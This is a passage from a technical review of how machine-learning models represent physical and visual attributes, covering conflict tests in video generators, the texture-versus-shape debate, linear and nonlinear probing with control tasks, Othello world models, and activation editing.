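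The most similar film depends on which attribute is compared. Kang and colleagues therefore tested all six pairs of colour, size, velocity and shape. For each pair, they trained on two combinations of values and tested on the other two. In the tests without shape, they first used only extreme values (radii of 0.7 and 1.4, velocities of 1.0 and 4.0), then repeated the tests with continuous values.

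| Conflict | First test | Test with continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour kept, shape changed | |
| Size and shape | Size kept, shape changed | |
| Velocity and shape | Velocity kept, shape changed | |
| Colour and size | Colour kept, size changed | Colour kept, size shifted slightly |
| Colour and velocity | Colour kept, velocity changed | Colour kept, velocity shifted a lot |
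| Size and velocity | Size kept, velocity changed | Both mostly kept, with a slight preference for size at the extremes |

In 1,400 tests of colour against shape, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned every red square into a ball and every blue ball into a square immediately after the given frames. In the first test of colour against size, the model changed the size and kept the colour in all 202 cases. Kang and colleagues combined the six results into a ranking, with colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape.

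The six results fit a single ranking, but this is only weak evidence for one underlying scale. If coin tosses had decided the six comparisons, the results would still have fit a single ranking 37.5% of the time (24 of the 64 possible outcomes).

### What the ranking depends on

The middle of the ranking depends heavily on the choice of extreme values. Kang and colleagues repeated three comparisons with continuous values, and only colour's advantage over velocity remained large. The models could usually combine colour with a new size, and size with a new velocity. The extreme values may matter because training data with one size of red ball and one size of blue ball only show size changing together with colour. If the red balls vary in size, the data provide some evidence that the two attributes are separate.

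The shifts seem to come from the conflict. Kang and colleagues ran control versions of the tests of colour against size and velocity using only red balls, and the predictions stayed accurate even at the extremes.

The fixed encoder is another possible cause, because it determines how far apart two videos are in the space where the diffusion model works. Kang and colleagues replaced it with the encoder from CogVideo, an openly available video generator, and reported the same order. But they describe comparisons of velocity with shape, size and colour, and none of colour with size. The results place velocity third and shape last, but do not show whether colour or size ranks first. Both encoders had also learned from other data beforehand, so the test does not show what would happen if the encoder and the diffusion model learned from the same simple videos.

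Kang and colleagues suggest that the ranking reflects how much each attribute changes the compressed film. In pixels, for example, turning a red ball blue changes the whole ball, while turning it into a square mainly changes the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball changes many more pixels than turning a square into one. The model then no longer always kept colour over shape, and could turn a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring.

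Counting pixels does not explain the rest of the ranking. In the test of colour against size, the training films showed small red balls and large blue ones. If a test film begins with a small blue ball, turning it red would change an area of $\pi \times 0.7^2 \approx 1.5$ square units, while enlarging it would change $\pi(1.4^2 - 0.7^2) \approx 4.6$. Changing the colour would therefore alter fewer pixels, but the model changed the size. Pixel counts also fail to explain why colour ranked above velocity. A ball of radius 1 that moves at 4.0 instead of 1.0 units per second is 0.9 units out of place by the third generated frame, and by then the wrong velocity affects more pixels than the wrong colour would. Distances in the encoder's space might still fit the ranking, but Kang and colleagues left precise measurements to future work.

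The kind of motion could matter too. All six comparisons used uniform motion. When a single object moves at constant velocity, its colour, size and shape have no effect on where it goes. In the simulator's collision films, all balls have the same density, so size determines mass and affects how the balls rebound. Keeping information about size would therefore help a model trained on collisions predict how the balls move.

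The ranking may also differ in models that have seen more varied data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on internet videos, on the uniform-motion films. It again made much larger velocity errors outside the training range, but the researchers did not report conflict tests on it. In a more complex simulation with falling and colliding objects, they increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60. Human judges then found 10 per cent of films with new combinations physically implausible, down from 67 per cent. In most of the failures the researchers observed, objects vanished or changed shape. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the low priority of shape, although objects could vanish for other reasons.

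Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks like this one for using synthetic scenes with little variety. In *YoCausal*, they instead test video generators on real footage played forwards and backwards. Their test concerns cause and effect, so it does not confirm or reverse the ranking. *LOCUS* (2026) offers an indirect comparison by estimating how many steps an image generator takes to settle each of 13 attributes as it builds a picture. The estimates are 163 steps for size and 186 for colour, but each is based on about a dozen usable pairs of pictures, and their uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank them. An attribute that is settled earlier would not necessarily win a conflict.

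### Texture and shape in photographs

A longer-running dispute concerns networks that classify photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

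People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it in 22.1 per cent of such answers, and three other networks in 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. A substantial share of all answers matched neither, because some of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these chose the shape 81 per cent of the time in the conflict test. The architecture was the same, so it could not by itself have caused the preference for texture. Texture had been enough to identify objects in the original photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right category in its top five guesses for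 70 per cent of the original photographs, but only 10 per cent of the repainted ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test's design favoured this result. The supposed textures in the conflict pictures also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as recognisable parts of a clock. Style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the picture than shape did. Human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

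Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one attribute at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the patches to disrupt the object's overall outline. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts, which they call local shape. They used a filter to smooth away fine texture while keeping most edges, and converted photographs to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

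| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks mainly depend on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training reduced this dependence in the same architecture, though Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern methods train on photographs with parts blocked out, which may specifically prepare a network for shuffled patches.

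### Why the two designs give different answers

The results could differ even if both teams had tested their networks perfectly. Suppose a classifier scores each category and outputs the one with the highest score. A familiar texture adds 3 points to a category's score, and a familiar shape adds 2.

| Picture | Points for cat | Points for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
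| Cat with an elephant's texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat without texture | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without shape | 3 | 0 | Cat |

In a conflict test this classifier always follows texture, but removing texture leaves its accuracy at 100 per cent because it can then use shape. The conflict test measures which attribute takes priority, while the removal test measures how much the classifier needs an attribute when the others remain. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 performs well without much texture, but this doesn't rule out that it would follow texture in a fair conflict test. Their stronger objection is that the conflicts in the earlier study were not fair.

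Burgert and colleagues' own test has a similar weakness, because it weakened the attributes by different amounts. They checked the transformations on 800 photographs, with nearly the same filter settings as in the experiment. By their measure, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape. This difference could explain some of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture and that shuffling creates artificial edges.

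Geirhos and colleagues ran tests of this kind with black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. Their networks recognised these much less well than people did. But networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, so the failures did not show that the missing texture was the cause. To avoid this problem, they made the conflict pictures look more like natural photographs. Shuffled photographs are also unfamiliar, so a network's failure on them does not show that the loss of shape was the cause.

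The dispute is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Under the definition of Burgert and colleagues, a network that recognises such a picture might be using local shape. The same behaviour can therefore count as evidence that a network uses texture or that it uses shape, depending on how the two are defined.

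The two studies agree more closely on the influence of the data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on medical and satellite images. The networks for medical images generally depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. Many tissue samples differ in colour, and fields and residential areas differ in surface pattern, so the networks seem to have learned what distinguishes the categories. When colour was removed from ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost only about 8 per cent of its accuracy. The fact that colour ranked first among the attributes of moving shapes therefore does not show that it is the most important attribute for vision models in general.

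### When a demonstration conflicts with a common rule

In the conflicts so far, the training data supported both attributes equally, or their relative support was not measured. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, deliberately made one alternative more common. Their benchmark, TailWorld, tests whether a model follows a physical rule it was just shown in a video or one that was common in its training.

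In the two-dimensional version, a disc collides with a movable round pillar. The rule specifies how bouncy the collision is and how the two objects' masses compare. The objects look the same under every rule and move the same way until they touch, so only a collision can reveal which rule applies. The model first receives a demonstration video with at least one collision. It then receives half a second of a new scene, with different starting positions and velocities and no collision yet, and must predict the next five seconds.

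For each new scene, Xiao and colleagues simulate two futures from the same starting point, one following the demonstrated rule and the other following the common rule. To test for bias, they select scenes in which the two futures clearly differ after the collision. By comparing the model's prediction with both futures, they can see whether it is wrong and whether the error moves it towards the common rule.

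They train on three mixtures. Examples of the rare rule always make up 5 per cent of the training samples, while examples of the common rule make up 5, 20 or 80 per cent, or 1, 4 or 16 times as many. Other rules fill the rest. Keeping the rare rule's share fixed ensures that a model doesn't fail simply because it had less practice with that rule as the common rule's share rose.

The length of the demonstration also varies, because favouring a common rule can be reasonable when the evidence is weak. If a rule is 16 times as common as its rival, an ideal predictor that expects the same frequencies in the test should switch to the rare rule only when the evidence favours it more than 16-fold. The short demonstration ends 0.6 seconds after the first collision, and the long one lasts six seconds. In principle, one precisely measured collision is enough, because the ratio of the objects' changes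 in velocity gives the ratio of their masses, and the ratio of their separation speed to their approach speed gives the bounciness. A model that still favours the common rule after a clear demonstration has failed to use the evidence.

Xiao and colleagues report a bias towards the common rule in MaNGO, an existing method that adapts its predictions to observed motion. In the trajectories they show for rare rules, MaNGO's predictions after the collision are closer to what the common rule would produce than to the true outcome. These examples show the direction of the bias, but not its average strength or how it grows from the 1:1 to the 16:1 mixture. The main accuracy figures don't measure these either. MaNGO's average position error in two dimensions, 0.177 metres, combines bias towards the common rule with every other kind of error.

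The paper's title is also broader than the experiment. MaNGO and the other methods trained on TailWorld receive object positions that a separate network extracted from the images, so the experiment tests how they use motion but not how they extract it from images. Xiao and colleagues also tested two large video generators, Cosmos and Wan, and both had much larger errors. But they did not train these generators on TailWorld, so the frequencies in its training mixtures cannot have caused those errors.

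Their own method, called RIFT, makes the influence of frequency explicit. For each rule from training, it calculates a cost $E$ that measures how poorly the rule explains the demonstration, allowing for small adjustments to the rule. If the common rule appeared $r$ times as often as the rare one, RIFT chooses the rare one when

$$E_{\text{common}} - E_{\text{rare}} > \tau \log r.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how much frequency counts. At $\tau = 1$, the common rule has no advantage in the 1:1 mixture, an advantage of 1.39 in the 4:1 mixture and 2.77 in the 16:1 mixture. If the costs are scaled to the noise in the measurements, 2.77 is the natural logarithm of the factor of 16 that an ideal predictor would require. At $\tau = 0$, frequency has no direct effect on the choice. At least in this system, a user can change $\tau$ after training to adjust how strongly familiar rules are favoured,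 without altering what the model has learned about motion.

RIFT reduced the average position error in two dimensions to 0.090 metres. In all three mixtures, short demonstrations greatly reduced its errors and full demonstrations kept them low. When Xiao and colleagues kept the new scene fixed and changed only the demonstrated rule, RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid case. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to identify rare rules, and a bias towards the common rule was avoidable.

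Large image and video generators show a similar tendency when given written instructions. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) tests them on ordinary, unconventional and impossible uses of tools. They perform worse as the scenes become stranger, and they often produce familiar patterns even when the instructions describe the unusual outcome. However, the test does not control for how often the generators saw each kind of scene in training, and strange scenes may also be harder to draw for other reasons.

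## Probes: which attributes can be read from a trained model

Conflict tests cover only attributes that an experimenter can set against each other. Probes test whether an attribute is present in the activations and need no such conflict, but the result depends on the kind of probe, its training labels and its place in the network. In the best-known case, changing the labels raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75 to over 99 per cent.

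### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has a model that reads lists of moves in a board game, and wants to know whether it represents the state of a certain square (empty, black or white). She runs the trained model on thousands of games and stores the activations of one layer as a vector $x$. She labels each vector with the true state of the square, which she can work out from the rules, and sets aside a fifth of these pairs for testing.

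A linear probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each possible answer $k$. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, to make the correct answers as probable as possible. The score is the share of the set-aside pairs for which the probe's most probable answer is correct. For a quantity such as mass, the probe is a linear regression and its score is usually $R^2$. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one extra layer between the activations and the answer.

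A probe's score should be compared with a baseline. If a square is empty in most positions, a probe that always answers "empty" does fairly well without using the activations. Researchers often also probe an untrained copy of the model, as Tan and colleagues did with their robot data.

A probe may also compute an attribute that the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, if a model stored only the list of moves in a game, a large probe could learn the rules, reconstruct the board and get a high score, even though the model had no representation of the board.

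### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure this danger, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on a second task with random labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the real task, the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The right tag can depend on the sentence, since "play" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "play" might always count as an adverb. Nothing about English helps predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

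A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives both as percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural probe can also memorise most of the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes than the linear probe's 97.2 per cent. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably make neural probes more selective.

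Comparing two parts of a model by selectivity can reverse the result of comparing them by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify each word more easily from the first layer, which would help them memorise. A 0.6-point difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one layer represents an attribute better than another, and the same caution applies to comparisons between attributes.

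Other researchers dispute the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. It would rank as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, but activations that identify a word already contain part of what the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as how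 many mistakes the probe makes.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe scores. But the control has to match the shortcut available in the data, and random labels for words would not help where the shortcut is position in a sequence. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when transplanted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so one control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had learned more than a state's position.

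### A model trained on lists of Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the colours from a list of moves requires tracking every capture.

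In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, such as "E3", which name the squares where a player can put a disc. The model receives only these tokens, without the board, the rules or even the fact that E3 is next to E4. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves.

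On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. That version's error rate was 0.02 per cent, so memorising whole games cannot explain the performance.

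They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47 per cent of squares. The next table shows the lowest error rate, in per cent, that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

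Nonlinear probes recovered the board almost perfectly from the model trained on random games. On an untrained network, the same probes did little better than linear ones, which is evidence that they were not computing the board themselves. Linear probes were only a few points more accurate on the trained model than on the untrained one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

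Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had last changed neither very recently nor very long ago. The rules of Othello treat a disc the same way whatever its age, so this is a small case of privilege within a single kind of attribute.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so the label of an unchanged disc switches after every move. The figures are probe accuracies in the best layer.

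| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game would score 61.8 per cent. A linear probe on an untrained network scored only 37 per cent, less than always answering "empty" would have scored in the earlier experiment, so the untrained-network probe is too weak a baseline to be very useful.

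Some arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much to a linear probe. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is "mine" if $m = ct$ equals $+1$, and "yours" if it equals $-1$. Multiplying both sides by $t$ gives

$$c = mt.$$

If the model stores $m$ and $t$ as separate directions in its activations, the colour is their product. A weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ cannot produce it, for the same reason it cannot produce "exclusive or". A nonlinear probe can multiply the two, which is why it succeeded with the labels black and white.

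This also accounts for the score of 75 per cent. A linear probe can read the state "empty", which is the same under both sets of labels. If about 53 per cent of squares are empty and the probe has to guess the colour of the others, it should be right on about 76 per cent of all squares ($0.53 + 0.47/2$). Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model determines very early which squares are empty. After the first layer's attention step, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

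Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the model's task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players, whereas a rule based on colour would need two versions. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

The interpreter's choice of labels can therefore determine whether an attribute appears to be linearly represented. Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the model mostly represented which squares were occupied. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since colour is the obvious way for a human to describe the board. In their hypothetical physics example, a neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly,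 but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

However, the choice of labels does not change what information the model contains. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, and nonlinear probes succeeded even with the less suitable one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of the world that ideally preserves its structure, and by that standard the two descriptions are equally good. Changing the labels revealed the format in which the model stores the board, which is a property of the model even though researchers found it only after trying the right labels.

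### Edits that changed the predicted moves

The probes show that the activations encode the board, but the model might not use that information to predict moves. To test whether it does, Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square, chose a new state for it and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new state. They repeated this in successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the old state from unedited information. The model then predicted the next move.

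To score the edit, they worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so one wrong move counts as two errors. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never been trained on such positions, so it could not have memorized the right moves for them.

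With the labels "mine" and "yours", adding a vector is enough to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by pushing the activations in each layer towards "mine" or "yours", which cut the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Pushing them towards "empty" removed a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe could also read which discs the latest move had captured, and subtracting the probe's "flipped" direction for one captured disc cut the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Nobody had expected the model to represent captures separately, and a list of attributes limited to the state of the board would have omitted them.

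Edits can also show which squares matter for a prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if the model had learned something about good play. The rules were the same for both, so the difference must come from the training games, though the championship set was also far smaller.

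### What Othello cannot distinguish

Othello is poorly suited to testing whether a model keeps more information about the world than its task requires. Li, Cao and Cheung, whose classification of state abstractions is described in the theory section, argue that most of the board can be recovered from the set of legal moves. If so, a model that kept only what it needed to predict those moves would still keep most of the board. A successful probe would not distinguish it from a model that had learned the board regardless of whether the task required it.

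Their argument is weaker late in the game. Whether a move is legal depends only on the discs in line with the square being played. If the last empty square is a corner, it shares a row, column or diagonal with 21 other squares, so the colours of the remaining 42 discs don't affect whether the move is legal. Endgames could therefore show whether the model keeps track of squares that no longer matter.

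Nanda and colleagues found that probes recover the board less accurately near the end of the game. From about the thirtieth move, the model often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a simpler method at this stage, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the model's representation of the board after the thirtieth move still reduces the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the model no longer needs a perfect board, or uses another method because it fails to compute one. Separate probe scores for the squares that still matter and those that do not would help decide between these explanations.

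Tests based on behaviour have the same limit. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) assesses language models on chess using the legal moves that follow from a position, rather than probes, which need access to a particular model's activations. This method can compare very different models, but it can detect a mistake about the board only if the mistake changes which moves are legal.

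### A task that separates the world from the goal

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a text-based task, RePlace, in which different attributes matter for different purposes. The text describes a row of containers, the objects in them, the agent's position and a desired arrangement. The model must write a series of actions that produces this arrangement. The agent can step left or right, grab an object from the container beside it, or put down an object it holds.

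In one example, the agent stands at a basket that contains a creature and a letter, and the goal arrangement leaves only the creature there. The best action is to grab the letter. Choosing it requires only the information that the letter comes next and is within reach. Evaluating the other actions also requires information about which containers the agent must visit afterwards. Predicting the result of any possible action would require the contents of every container. The containers' names, such as "Basket B", affect neither the goal nor the effects of actions.

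The team trained two-layer neural probes on the activations from which the model produces its next action. They scored each probe with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed and false answers. Some attributes are easier to guess than others, so they converted the score $x$ into a recovery rate,

$$\frac{\max(x-\beta,\,0)}{1-\beta} \times 100\%,$$

where $\beta$ is the score from random guesses that follow the frequencies of the answers. If a probe scores 0.8 and guessing scores 0.5, the recovery rate is 60 per cent. A probe no better than guessing gets zero.

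They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia, and trained another small transformer from scratch. With two worked examples in its prompt, Llama2-13b (13 billion parameters) reached the desired arrangement in 3.07 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, it succeeded in 88.30 per cent. The recovery rates below, in per cent, are for the prompted and fine-tuned versions of this model.

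| Attribute | What requires it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | Best action | 18 | 92 |
| Next object to handle | Best action | 12 | 80 |
| Order of containers to visit | Values of actions | 0 | 59 |
| Objects within reach | Values of actions | 44 | 91 |
| Agent's position | Values of actions, dynamics | 17 | 98 |
| Objects the agent holds | Values of actions, dynamics | 32 | 29 |
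| Contents of each container | Dynamics | 4 | 8 |
| Names of the containers | Nothing in the task | 21 | 18 |

Fine-tuning made most of the attributes relevant to the goal much easier to recover, but hardly changed how well the contents of the containers could be recovered. One exception was the objects the agent holds. These matter to the goal because the agent can put down only what it is holding, yet their recovery rate stayed at about 30 per cent. Models also keep some details that the task never requires. For example, the recovery rate for the names of the containers was about 40 per cent in Phi3-17b without fine-tuning.

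Changing the task gives more direct evidence of the trainer's influence. In the original version, an object's colour is a distraction. Li, Cao and Cheung created another version in which the agent sometimes has to paint an object a different colour. They fine-tuned Llama2-13b on each version and probed for whether a nearby object was not already a given colour, which determines whether the agent may paint it that colour. The recovery rate for this fact was zero in the original version and 37.70 per cent in the painting version. Even in the painting version, the rate for each object's actual colour was only 1.92 per cent, so the model had kept a fact derived from colour that its actions required, but almost nothing of the colour itself that the probe could recover.

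Less purposeful training data did not produce a more general world model. When Llama3-8b was fine-tuned on action sequences that included random legal moves, the average recovery rate for the attributes that determine the dynamics fell slightly, from 30.6 to 27.4 per cent.

Despite the low score for the containers' contents, this information was still present elsewhere in the model. When Li, Cao and Cheung probed the fine-tuned Llama2-13b's activations at the words that name the objects, the recovery rate for an object's container was 95.71 per cent. A transformer can attend to earlier words whenever it needs them, so it does not need to copy the whole arrangement to the position where it chooses an action. The finding that models discard the full state of the world therefore applies only to that position.

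### Whether models keep only what the next token needs

RePlace might suggest the general rule that a model represents an attribute if and only if it needs that attribute to predict the next token. A series of small experiments in 2026 tested this rule on transformers with at most 13 million parameters. For two of the seven kinds of data, the experimenter recorded predictions in a public repository before training the models, so that nobody could adjust the rule to fit the results.

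The first test used paths through mazes of 8 by 8 cells. To predict the next step, a model needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The recorded prediction was that a probe for the starting cell, applied late in the path, would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe's accuracy was 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

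The experimenter then weakened the rule. A transformer might carry input tokens forward whether or not they are useful, but it should not compute useless attributes of its own. The next test used records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. As the weaker rule predicted, a probe could read the size of the first response in a session, with an advantage of 0.17 over the untrained network. The rule also predicted that the number of large responses so far would be absent, because the model would have to count them. This prediction failed, like the earlier one. The advantage was 0.29, and 0.22 after correcting for how far the session had progressed.

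In a model trained on Bach's music, the beat's position within the bar was no easier to read than in an untrained network, as the original rule would imply. Distance was missing from the maze model, although the rule required it. The experimenter acknowledged that nobody had checked how often the maze model produced valid steps, and that the correction for position in the web sessions was added after the data came in.

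The failed predictions do not refute the idea that usefulness guides what a model represents. A count of large responses may not be needed to predict the next request, but it could still help, because a session with many large responses may well continue that way. It is hard to know in advance that an attribute is completely useless to a predictor.

The apparent conflict with RePlace also depends on how high a recovery rate researchers require before they say a model retains an attribute. If all 64 starting cells were equally common, guessing would be right 1.6 per cent of the time, and an accuracy of 0.20 would correspond to a recovery rate of about 19 per cent. Llama2-13b had a rate of 18 per cent for the names of the containers, and Li, Cao and Cheung cited similar figures as evidence that models discard such details. The comparison is rough, because they scored their probes with F1 instead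 of accuracy. But both sets of results fit a model that encodes useful attributes strongly and others weakly.

Training can also reward a transformer for storing information that it will need only at later tokens, because the activations at one token feed into the calculations at later ones. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites 2025 work by Dong and colleagues in which the hidden states for a prompt encoded attributes of the whole upcoming response. It concludes that language models build representations far richer than their training objective requires. That conclusion is hard to establish, because attributes of the whole response help predict many of its tokens.

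### Space and time in language models

Probes on ordinary language models have to use attributes whose true values researchers can look up, such as geographical location. A researcher can feed the model place names, record the activations and train a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. For time, the inputs could be the names of historical events and the target could be the year. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that Llama-2 encodes both location and time linearly. *From Tokens to States* (2026) still presents this result as evidence of world models in language models. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about the positions of objects.

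A probe can score highly on a whole map even if the model represents some regions less accurately than others. Suppose the places in a test are split equally between two regions whose centres are 60 degrees of longitude apart, and longitudes within each region vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The total variance is then $30^2 + 10^2 = 1{,}000$. A probe that predicts the centre of the correct region for every place has a mean squared error of 100, so its $R^2$ is 0.90, although it does not distinguish between places in the same region. If it predicts every longitude in one region perfectly but still predicts only the centre of the other, its $R^2$ rises only to 0.95.

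Text covers some regions far more thoroughly than others, so a probe's accuracy may well differ between regions. To find such differences, researchers have to score each region separately and compare the probe with a baseline that always guesses the region's centre. The same applies to time, because a probe could score well across several thousand years by getting only the century right. Without separate scores, we can't tell whether a language model that represents space represents Ghana as accurately as France.

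A location can also be readable without much computation by the network. In the 2026 experiments, probes could recover roughly where each route had reached on the map from transformers trained on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. The experimenter also replaced the activations at one point of a route with those from another and checked whether the model continued from the new place. Most of the effect of this replacement, 0.74 out of 0.94, was already present in the embedding table, which stores one fixed vector for each point on the map. The models learned these vectors from which points tend to occur near each other in the routes, and look them up before any layer combines one step of a route with the next.

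A probe that reads the position of each maze cell from a model would not show whether the model can use those positions to plan a route. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* instead tests language models by their behaviour in mazes. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 80 to 86 per cent accuracy on small mazes with a text format that lists which cells are adjacent, but the paper reports large discrepancies in spatial reasoning across its experiments.

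## Interventions: which attributes the model uses

A probe can read an attribute from a model that does not use it correctly, as happened with drag in PokeWorld. Researchers tested use directly by editing the Othello model's activations, and they have run similar tests on language models, video models and game simulators. The results depend on the editing method, and a 2025 theorem shows that a flexible enough method can support almost any claim about what a network does.

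### Erasing an attribute and shifting it

To erase an attribute, a researcher first trains a linear probe to predict it. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector $w$ that points in one direction in the space of activations. She then removes the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

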